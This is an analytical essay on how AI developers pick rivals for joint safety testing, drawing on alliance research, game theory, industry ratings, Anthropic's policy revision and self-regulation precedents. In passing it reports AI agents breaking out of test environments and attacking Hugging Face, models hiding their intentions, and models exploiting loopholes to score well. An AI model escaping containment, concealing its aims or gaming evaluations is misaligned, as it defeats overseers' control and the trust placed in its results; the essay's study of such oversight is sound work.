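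Similar tests mostly reduce the value of working together. Suppose a model has 100 serious weaknesses and its developer's own tests find 60. One rival uses nearly the same methods and also finds 60, but the developer already knew about 55 of them, so the rival adds only five. A second rival finds only 40, but its methods are so different that it is just as likely to find a weakness the developer missed as one the developer found. It therefore finds 40% of the 40 that the developer missed, which is 16, more than three times as many as the first rival adds.

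Developers don't know how many weaknesses they have missed, but they can run a small trial on an older model and count how many of a candidate's findings are new to them. Meserole gave a related reason for variety when he told Congress that no single method can fully capture what a model can do in cyberspace. He recommended a mixture that included automated benchmarks, expert-led exercises, red-teaming and studies of how much a model improves human users' performance. A developer strong in benchmarks would do well to look for a partner strong in another of these methods.

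One exception is when a developer finds that its model hides its intentions. It may then want a rival to repeat exactly the same test before anyone acts on the result. Partners that use different methods also need to be able to compare their findings, or one company might treat a finding as an emergency while the other gives it low priority. The Forum's jailbreak scale should help with this. It combines scores for the capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likened it to the CVSS system for rating software flaws. The scale is new, though, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

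By this reasoning, the best partner has similar models, different tests and different customers. Such a company may not exist, because there are few frontier developers and the ones with the most similar models tend to be the closest competitors. A developer therefore usually has to compromise on at least one of these criteria.

### A worked example

Scoring the candidates makes the developer's trade-offs clearer. In this invented example, a developer scores two rivals from 0 to 10 on four criteria. Capacity means the staff, computing power and time the rival could put into the project. A high score for protection from leakage means the rival would have little opportunity or reason to exploit what it learned. Trust is not among the criteria because a developer has to judge it from the candidate's past behavior.

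| Criterion | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |
| Compatibility | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Capacity | 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection from leakage | 0.2 | 1 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Candidate A has excellent tests of a kind the developer lacks, but it sells almost the same product to the same customers. A has the highest average score. However, if the developer requires a score of at least 4 on every criterion, A fails on leakage and only B remains.

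The weighted average lets a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another. With these weights, one extra point of complementarity makes up for two points of leakage protection. A's three-point lead in complementarity therefore cancels B's six-point lead in protection, and A comes out ahead because of its scores on compatibility and capacity. The formula is acceptable only if the developer would agree to that trade. A manager who would never hand over a valuable training method in return for better tests shouldn't use it.

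The result is also sensitive to the weights. If the developer raises the weight on leakage and keeps the other three in the same proportions, B overtakes A once the weight passes about 0.27. Few people could explain why leakage should have a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.3, yet that difference changes the choice of partner. When a small change like this reverses the order, the developer should collect more evidence about leakage instead of debating its exact weight.

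Averaging works well when the possible losses are limited and the developer can repair them. A partner with little capacity may take three months over a test that should take one, but the wait may be worth it if nothing urgent depends on the test and the partner's methods are unusually good. Awkward working practices can also be tolerable in a short project. In such cases, a strict minimum would exclude good candidates for faults the developer could accept.

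A minimum is better for any criterion where failure would ruin the project or do permanent damage. Revealing a training method to a rival can't be undone, and a skilled partner doesn't help if it never assigns anyone to the work. The Forum's admission criteria are minimums, so superb models can't make up for having no safety reviews.

Minimums alone are also flawed, because a mediocre candidate that scores 4 on everything would pass while A failed. The developer should use minimums to remove unacceptable candidates and then rank the rest by their average. It should also set the minimums before it scores anyone, or its staff may be tempted to change them for a favourite.

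Scores are estimates, and errors in them matter most near the minimum. If scores could be off by two points, A's true score for leakage protection is at most 3, and the developer can reject it with some confidence. A candidate that scored 3 might deserve a 5 and should get a closer look. The developer would also benefit from having people from research, security and sales score the candidates separately. If the researchers give a rival 7 for leakage protection and the sales staff give it 2, the developer should resolve the disagreement rather than rely on the average of 4.5. The sales staff may know, for instance, that the rival is about to launch a competing product.

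A low score can also be a reason to change the project. Suppose the developer lets A test only models already on sale and has a third-party evaluator hold the detailed results. This might raise A's leakage score from 1 to 5, but the tests would be shallower, so its complementarity score might fall from 9 to 7. A's average would still be 7.0, but A would now pass the minimum and rank above B. If no version of the project gets a candidate past the minimum without making the test pointless, the developer should give the work to an evaluator or a government institute.

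## Judging whether a rival will keep its word

A rival can meet every criterion of fit and still use what it learns in a joint test to win its partner's customers. A developer can see most of a candidate's skills in advance, but it has to infer the candidate's reliability from what the candidate would gain by cheating and how well it has kept earlier promises.

### Competence and intentions, people and companies

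Trusting a partner means expecting that it can do what it promised (trust in its competence) and that it will try to, without exploiting its partner (trust in its intentions). A developer that sends a rival a working jailbreak needs both kinds of trust. A careless rival may leave the jailbreak on a badly protected server, and an unscrupulous one may demonstrate it to a bank that both companies want as a customer. The developer can inspect the server before it sends anything, but it can't inspect the rival's intentions, and a rival with bad intentions can do more damage if it is very competent.

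Evidence about a developer's competence is easily mistaken for evidence about its intentions. The break-ins of 2026 are a good reason to doubt how well OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could contain their agents, but they are weak evidence about whether any of the four would betray a partner.

Trust between two researchers also differs from trust between their employers. A common definition of trust between organisations is the extent to which the members of one share a trusting attitude towards the other (Zaheer and Harris, 2006). Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) measured both kinds of trust in 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry. The two were related but distinct, and they affected negotiations and performance in different ways. The study found only some support for the expected link between trust and performance.

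Safety researchers at rival developers often know each other, and some have worked together. They may trust each other much more than their employers do. But a researcher at Google can't promise what Google's sales staff will do with a finding, and may not be there next year. Before relying on a friendship, a developer should find out who at the rival has the authority to make commitments for the company.

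### What repeated dealings teach

*Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, Ranjay Gulati's 1995 study, examined alliances that companies in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and the car industry announced between 1970 and 1989. Companies that had worked together before were more likely to rely on a contract alone, without shared ownership. Gulati took this as a sign that familiarity had produced trust, but he didn't measure trust directly. Repeat partners may instead have learned to write better contracts. Companies that cheated each other also tend not to form a second alliance, so repeat partners are mostly pairs whose earlier alliances went well.

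Using data on suppliers of two American carmakers, Gulati and Sytch (2008) found that trust did not grow steadily with experience, because companies tended to be ambivalent early in a relationship. One successful project may therefore do little to establish trust.

*Friends, Acquaintances, or Strangers?* (Li, Eden, Hitt and Ireland, 2008) found something similar in 1,159 research alliances. The more radical the innovation an alliance was meant to produce, the more likely companies were to choose friends, with whom they had worked repeatedly, over strangers. But they preferred strangers to acquaintances, with whom they had worked once or twice, possibly because companies lower their guard with acquaintances before they have good reason to. The study covers only which partners companies chose, so it doesn't show whether they were right to avoid acquaintances.

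By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic are acquaintances. In 2025 they completed a joint evaluation, and Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude.

Krishnan, Martin and Noorderhaven (2006) studied 126 international alliances and found that trust was more strongly associated with good performance when partners had reason to worry about each other's behaviour, for instance because they competed. The association was weaker when the business environment was unstable, perhaps because partners who trust each other are slower to look for new information. These findings suggest that AI developers have one reason to value trust more than most companies do, because they compete with each other, and one reason to value it less, because their industry is very unstable.

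*Working Together and Working It Out*, a study of 102 contract disputes in the files of a European law firm, considers whether earlier conflicts undermine the trust built through repeated dealings. If they do, companies with a long history together may find it harder to settle their next dispute privately. A developer should therefore ask how a rival's past projects went wrong and how it responded, as well as how many projects it has completed.

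### Whether a contract can replace trust

Some scholars think detailed contracts crowd out trust. The best-known evidence comes from laboratory experiments that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan reported in 2002. Participants who cooperated under a binding contract tended to attribute their partner's good behaviour to the contract, and trust fell when the experimenters removed it. Participants with a non-binding agreement were more likely to attribute cooperation to their partner's character, which gave them a reason to keep trusting that partner.

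Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, after surveying managers who bought in information services. Companies with more detailed contracts tended to have more cooperative relationships, and companies did better with both. A good contract can help partners trust each other by settling in advance who does what, and that trust can help them deal with problems the contract missed.

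Most of the later evidence favours Poppo and Zenger. In 2015 Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau combined 149 studies covering about 33,000 relationships between organisations and found that contracts and trust mostly complement each other. Both were associated with better performance and less opportunism. These are correlations, though, and competent managers may be good at both contracts and relationships. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, point out that most empirical studies of trust measure it only once, which makes it hard to tell whether trust or the contract came first.

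The surveys and experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the surveys mostly cover relationships in which the contract is still in force, whereas the experiments show what happens to trust when the contract is removed. AI developers need to consider both situations. A contract can state who may see a jailbreak and when they must delete it, but models change so quickly that partners will soon face cases it doesn't cover. If a rival has helped only when the contract required it, its partner will have learned little about how it behaves without one, so it makes sense to leave some low-risk cooperation voluntary. An unrequested warning about a flaw in a common software library is better evidence of a rival's goodwill than a required monthly report.

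### When a selfish rival keeps cooperating

A rival can keep its word without goodwill. Lewicki and colleagues describe a research tradition that treats trust as a rational choice, such as the choice to cooperate in a game. The standard game is the prisoner's dilemma. If two developers exchange red-team findings every few months, each can deal honestly or cheat in every round, for example by using its partner's finding to improve its own product.

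If both developers are honest, each gets R. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets S. If both cheat, each gets P. Because T > R > P > S, a developer in a single round always does better by cheating, whatever the other does. For illustration, let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −4.

Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose each developer is honest until the other cheats, after which neither ever cooperates again and both get P in every round. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a developer values the next round compared with this one. Honesty is then worth

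R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Cheating yields T once and P from then on, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the payoff from cheating rises to T = 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. The victim's payoff, S, doesn't affect the threshold because a selfish rival ignores the harm it does to its partner.

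δ combines patience with the chance that there will be another round. A developer that values the next round at 90% of this one, and thinks it 80% likely to happen, has a δ of 0.72. It would be honest when T is 5 but cheat when T is 9.

T can rise for an AI developer when a finding contains a technique that also improves its product, or arrives just before a launch or a large sale. Askell and colleagues argue that close competition also raises T.

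δ falls when a developer cares less about the future or expects the relationship to end. According to the commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, Anthropic was due to sell its shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Outside shareholders may make a company more concerned with the next quarter's results, although a scandal would also hurt its share price. Zvi also thinks it possible that AI researchers far better than humans will arrive within a year. A manager who expects that may see few rounds left and a very large prize for whoever gets there first. If both partners know which round will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to be honest in it, and then the threat of a breakdown no longer supports honesty in the round before, and so on back to the start.

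The most serious omission is undetected cheating. A developer may never learn that a rival trained on its test outputs or left its best discovery out of a report. Suppose the victim notices cheating with probability q in each round and never accuses an honest partner. A rival that gets away with it can cheat again, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]

| Chance of noticing, per round | Threshold for δ when T = 5 | Threshold for δ when T = 9 |
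|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The developer with a δ of 0.72 stays honest at T = 5 only if its partner has at least a 39% chance of catching it. Better detection can therefore encourage honesty as much as a more patient partner can. A simple way to check a rival's honesty is to let it test an older model with a few weaknesses the developer already knows about and see whether it reports them. If the rival leaves one out, however, it may have lacked the skill to find it.

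The model also leaves out false accusations. If there is a 5% chance in each round that a developer will mistake an honest error for cheating, a policy of never cooperating again after suspected cheating will end cooperation after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. A milder response, such as suspending the exchange for one round, makes cooperation more likely to survive mistakes but deters cheating less.

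A threat to end cooperation permanently if a partner cheats may not be believable in safety work. A developer that discovers that a rival's agents can attack hospitals should warn the rival, even if the rival has cheated it before. Partners can credibly threaten to withhold only what they would be willing to keep to themselves, such as early access to a new test. But other developers may hear about the cheating and refuse to work with the culprit, which makes cheating less attractive. Even when developers are patient enough for cooperation to be possible, it is not certain, because two developers that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

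### Compliance studies and ratings

A kept promise is better evidence of reliability when keeping it required a large sacrifice. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable company keeps 95% of its promises. An opportunistic one keeps 90% of those that require little sacrifice but only 30% of those that require a lot. If the rival keeps one promise that required little sacrifice, a developer should raise its estimate that the rival is reliable from 50% to 51%. If the promise required a lot, the estimate should rise to 76%. Publishing a safety framework usually requires little sacrifice, while holding back a finished model until an outside test is complete requires a lot.

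In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator for which they found sufficient evidence. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

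The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. At least one indicator was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, so membership itself helped, but even two such indicators would account for less than 7 points of the difference.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public proof, so it may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. The companies scored only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and some may have had sound security reasons for saying little. Some high scores are also hard to interpret. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something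 contradictory elsewhere.

The indicators closest to the planned work matter more to a prospective partner than the total. Nine of the sixteen companies had evidence of sharing information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

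| Company | White House score, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Information-sharing grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | B- |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | Not rated | Not rated |
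| Cohere | 43% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | D- | D |
| xAI | Not a signatory | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | F | D- |

Both sources put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but both depend heavily on what companies publish, so they aren't independent checks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or is the average of an A and an F.

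Companies can also object that the institute is not a neutral judge. Its indicators include whether they answered its own survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that refused to sign that statement might still be careful with a partner's secrets. The evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect how companies handled the worst incidents of 2026.

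eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A new tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measures that more directly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But on resisting hidden malicious instructions, two other Google models came first. Such results may help a developer judge a rival's technical competence, but they vary a lot by model and task, and models that behave well can come from a company that doesn't.

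None of these ratings measures whether a company kept a private promise to a competitor. The information-sharing grade mostly covers public disclosure, and only one of its ten indicators mentions reporting incidents to other companies. A developer could learn more by asking the rival's third-party evaluators whether they got the promised access, although their contracts may prevent them from answering.

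### Incidents and departures

A company that searches harder for incidents finds more of them, so the number it discloses is a misleading measure of its honesty. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going through its own test records. A rival that never looked would have had nothing to report. Better evidence is who found the problem, how long the company took to disclose it and whether it did so voluntarily. Google did poorly on the last two points. It waited about four months to disclose its model's break-ins, and did so only after a newspaper asked. A research partner would need to hear much sooner if its own findings leaked.

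Staff turnover matters because much of the trust between companies depends on relationships between individuals. If the two researchers who designed a joint test leave, their successors may not know each other, even if the companies have worked together before. The departing researchers may also take a partner's findings to a third company. A developer can reduce the damage by making sure several people on each side know what the companies agreed.

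Researchers who resign over safety may be giving a warning, but only some are free to explain why they left. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) not to use such agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Silence from former Meta employees is therefore less reassuring than silence from former Anthropic employees, and public complaints about Anthropic may partly reflect its staff's greater freedom to complain.

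### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Changes to a company's published promises are among the few signs of reliability that any rival can check. In the best-known case, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* that the original 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The new version removed that commitment but kept the safeguards already in place.

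Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while others went ahead might not make the world safer, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly, that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, and that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, laboratory trials of whether models help with biological weapons took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

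Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They were critical of the change at first but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also acknowledge that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and that the company had failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

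The pledge always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A rival that compared the 2023 and 2024 versions could have seen the pledge weaken 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

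A smaller revision may matter more to a partner. In May 2025, the same month it began applying its security standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right about the risk to the public, but a rival whose secrets are on Anthropic's computers has its own reasons to worry about insiders.

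Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping the pledge it dropped, and no rival had promised anything in return. It would give up far less by keeping a promise not to reuse a red-team finding, and, as in the repeated game, a partner could retaliate if it broke that promise. Dropping the pledge is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic would misuse a finding, but it is good evidence that Anthropic won't hold back a model for long if its competitors don't do the same.

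Anthropic's new policy makes its safety commitments depend on where its competitors stand. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, with delays if necessary. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it promises only to make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Rivals could supply some of that information through joint tests, and they could give Anthropic a reason to strengthen its safeguards by proving that theirs work.

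Anthropic later did pause some of its training without a pledge, though only after its models had done the kind of harm that a pause is meant to prevent. Anthropic said in an April update that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in the summer both it and OpenAI paused some of their training after their agents' break-ins. More than 1,100 employees of the leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

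Refusing to work with any company that has weakened a promise to pause would leave a developer with few partners. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. It is more useful to look at promises similar to those a partner would ask for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause pledge. In the same log, Anthropic admits to several minor failures under the first version of the policy, including a set of tests that it finished three days late.

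## Choosing the form of the arrangement and who is admitted

A developer that has found a rival it can rely on still has to decide how formal their cooperation should be. The two could write a paper together in a few months or spend a year setting up an organisation with its own inspectors. Formal arrangements can do things that lighter ones can't, such as checking whether members keep their promises. They also cost more and give the founders power over companies that join later or stay out.

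### From a shared paper to a standards body

The table compares five forms of cooperation, from lightest to heaviest. The entries are rough judgements, and a badly drafted contract could change any of them.

| Form | Cost | Exposure | Speed | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly written paper | Some researchers' time | Very little beyond what the authors publish | Weeks to months | The others publish without it |
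| Bilateral project | A small team and some lawyers at each company | High, but to only one rival | Weeks, once both have signed a contract | The project ends |
| Membership forum | Annual fees and staff time | Low to moderate, because members choose what to share | Slow on anything that needs agreement | The others carry on and pay more |
| Independent go-between | Fees and a secure system | High to the go-between, low to rivals | Slow to set up, fast afterwards | The others carry on, but the go-between still knows the leaver's secrets |
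| Standards body with audits | A large permanent staff, plus the cost of obeying the rules | High to auditors, lower to rivals | Probably a year or more before the first audit | The rules lose force, unless leaving is expensive |

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write a paper on whether developers can keep monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. A joint paper like this is easy to agree to because it doesn't commit the researchers' employers to anything. For the same reason, it is of little use to a developer that needs a rival to change its practices.

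A bilateral project can go much deeper, but it is hard to extend to a whole industry. Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If five developers did this, each new model would go to four rivals, so 20 tests would be needed if each developer released one model.

A membership forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, spreads the cost and survives departures more easily. If one of six members paying equal fees leaves, the other five each pay 20% more, whereas if one of three leaves, the other two each pay 50% more. But the least enthusiastic member of a forum can delay or weaken anything that needs everyone's consent.

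Rivals that don't want to share findings directly can give them to a go-between, which tells each company only what it needs to know. Aviation has used this method since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and removes the names before passing on the lessons. It has this role partly because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that licenses them. An AI go-between could tell Google to check its agents for a certain weakness without saying who had found it. However, anonymity is much weaker among a few developers than among thousands of pilots, because if the go-between had only three clients, Google would know that the finding came from one of the other two.

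Third-party evaluators are the obvious candidates for this role. The Greek news site Infocom reported Altman as saying that OpenAI intends to place outside evaluators in its development teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. An evaluator embedded in both companies would be well placed to notice a flaw their models shared. But it could warn them only if both contracts allowed it to, and a hacker who broke into its systems might get both companies' secrets.

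A standards body can set rules for companies that don't trust each other and send someone to check compliance, which none of the lighter forms can do. But it is far too slow for emergencies. If two developers discover a jailbreak that works on both their models, they need to talk to each other within days, even if they both belong to a standards body. It makes sense to use the lightest form that can do the job, and many developers will need several forms at once.

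### Doing less together

Research on alliances used to concentrate on legal form. A joint venture seemed safest for companies worried about leakage, because partners that own something together lose money if they ruin it. Joanne Oxley and Rachelle Sampson pointed out in 2004 that companies can also narrow the scope of the alliance, the range of activities it covers.

Oxley and Sampson studied about 200 international research alliances among makers of electronics and telecommunications equipment. They counted an alliance as narrow in scope if the partners only did research together, and broad if they also manufactured or marketed products together. Partners that competed directly in the same product markets were more likely to choose a narrow scope. Oxley and Sampson argued that even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors well enough for them to share freely, so these competitors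 limit the alliance to work they can finish without sharing much.

The study covers only alliances that companies formed, so it can't show how many competitors gave up on cooperating, or whether the narrow alliances leaked less than broad ones would have. It does suggest that a developer should try changing the task before paying lawyers to design a more elaborate organisation. Suppose two developers plan to test each other's agents, repair the faults together and agree on when the agents are safe to launch. The repairs would reveal training methods, and the launch decision would reveal commercial plans. If they only run the tests and each repairs its own agent, they avoid most of that exposure and still learn about the faults.

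A narrow scope also has a drawback, because some problems only make sense to someone who has seen the whole system. If a tester reports that an agent escaped but can't look at how its developer trained it, the developer may still not know the cause. The partners can start with the tests and add joint repairs later, when they know each other better. Starting broad and narrowing later works less well, since neither company can take back what it has already revealed.

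### What competing chip makers were willing to share

SEMATECH is the best-known case of competitors changing the scope of a joint project after it began. Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel and IBM, formed the consortium in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japan. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

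SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop better manufacturing processes together. But a company's process was often its main advantage over the other members, so they were reluctant to send their best knowledge to a shared factory. Within a few years SEMATECH had shifted most of its effort to working with the American companies that supplied all the members with equipment. Every member could benefit from a better machine for etching chips without explaining how it planned to use it.

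Three of SEMATECH's fourteen members had left by 1993, and at least two of them, LSI Logic and Micron, were unhappy that the consortium had moved away from manufacturing processes. Smaller companies outside the consortium also complained. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, argued that SEMATECH used public money to help his largest competitors.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) measured how membership in SEMATECH affected research spending. Members' total spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from paying for the same work several times. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies before and after 1987 and found that membership reduced total research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year across all members.

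Irwin and Klenow took this as support for the idea that SEMATECH reduced duplication. If so, the members got similar results for less money and had good reason to fund the consortium themselves, as they did after federal support ended in 1996. But spending measures effort rather than results, and members could also have cut useful research. The fourteen were also among the largest companies in the industry, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't capture.

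A fall in spending would be more worrying in AI safety. Suppose five developers each spend 10 on testing agents, and a joint programme does the same tests for a total of 20, saving them 30. The public gains if they spend the savings looking for new weaknesses. If they spend the money on faster models instead, all five will be relying on the same tests and may miss the same problems. Developers that set up a joint programme should therefore agree on how to use the savings. They could, for instance, promise to keep their own safety budgets at the previous level for two years.

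AI developers could easily copy SEMATECH's second plan. Their equivalent of a manufacturing process is a training method, and their equivalent of an etching machine is a practice network for testing agents. Google and Meta both used Irregular's test environments, and both had models escape. They could jointly pay for better environments, or for someone to inspect the existing ones, without telling each other anything about how they train Gemini or Muse.

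### Self-policing with and without penalties

SEMATECH's members only had to do research together, but a standards body also has to get its members to behave better. Two other industries show how much its success depends on what happens to members that fail to improve.

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had told the industry to set high standards and police itself, and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant watching people work. The team then writes a detailed report and rates the plant. The institute doesn't publish the reports, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes.

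*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes why companies took the inspections seriously. The title refers to their shared fear that another accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant in the country. Chief executives learned how their plants compared with others at an annual meeting of their peers, and few wanted to be at the bottom. The industry's insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, reinforced these pressures with its power to close a plant.

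The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on that agency. The institute's inspectors criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably helped remove them, but it hadn't been enough before the government acted.

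American nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following years, but the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute. The industry also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because most power companies then had regional monopolies and could teach each other better procedures without losing customers.

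The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. During the programme's first decade, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel members for failing to meet the codes.

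Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used public data on toxic emissions to compare members with non-members. They covered more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

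One explanation is that dirty companies had the most to gain from a good name and could get it without cleaning up. Another is that members were larger and better known, and may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to address this problem by comparing similar plants, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Together, the two studies give strong reason not to treat membership as proof of good conduct, though neither shows that every voluntary programme makes things worse.

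The nuclear institute seems to have done better mainly because nuclear companies had something to lose if they ignored its inspectors. Inspection alone wasn't enough at Peach Bottom, where the inspectors found the problems but couldn't get them fixed. An AI standards body would need a similar way to penalize developers. Insurers could charge more for a developer that fails an audit, banks and hospitals could refuse to buy from it, or a government could stop it from launching a model. A government ban is the most reliable of these, because a customer that wants the best coding agent may not ask about its maker's audit.

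### The plan for SAFA

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American body that would assess the most advanced models before release. He suggested the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as an example. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry funds it, but a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

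The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. It would test those models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before launch. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

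The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing such a body before Amodei called for slower development in an essay on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two. Chris Lehane, its head of policy, told reporters that the three had been cooperating on a safety framework for several weeks, but he didn't say what was in it.

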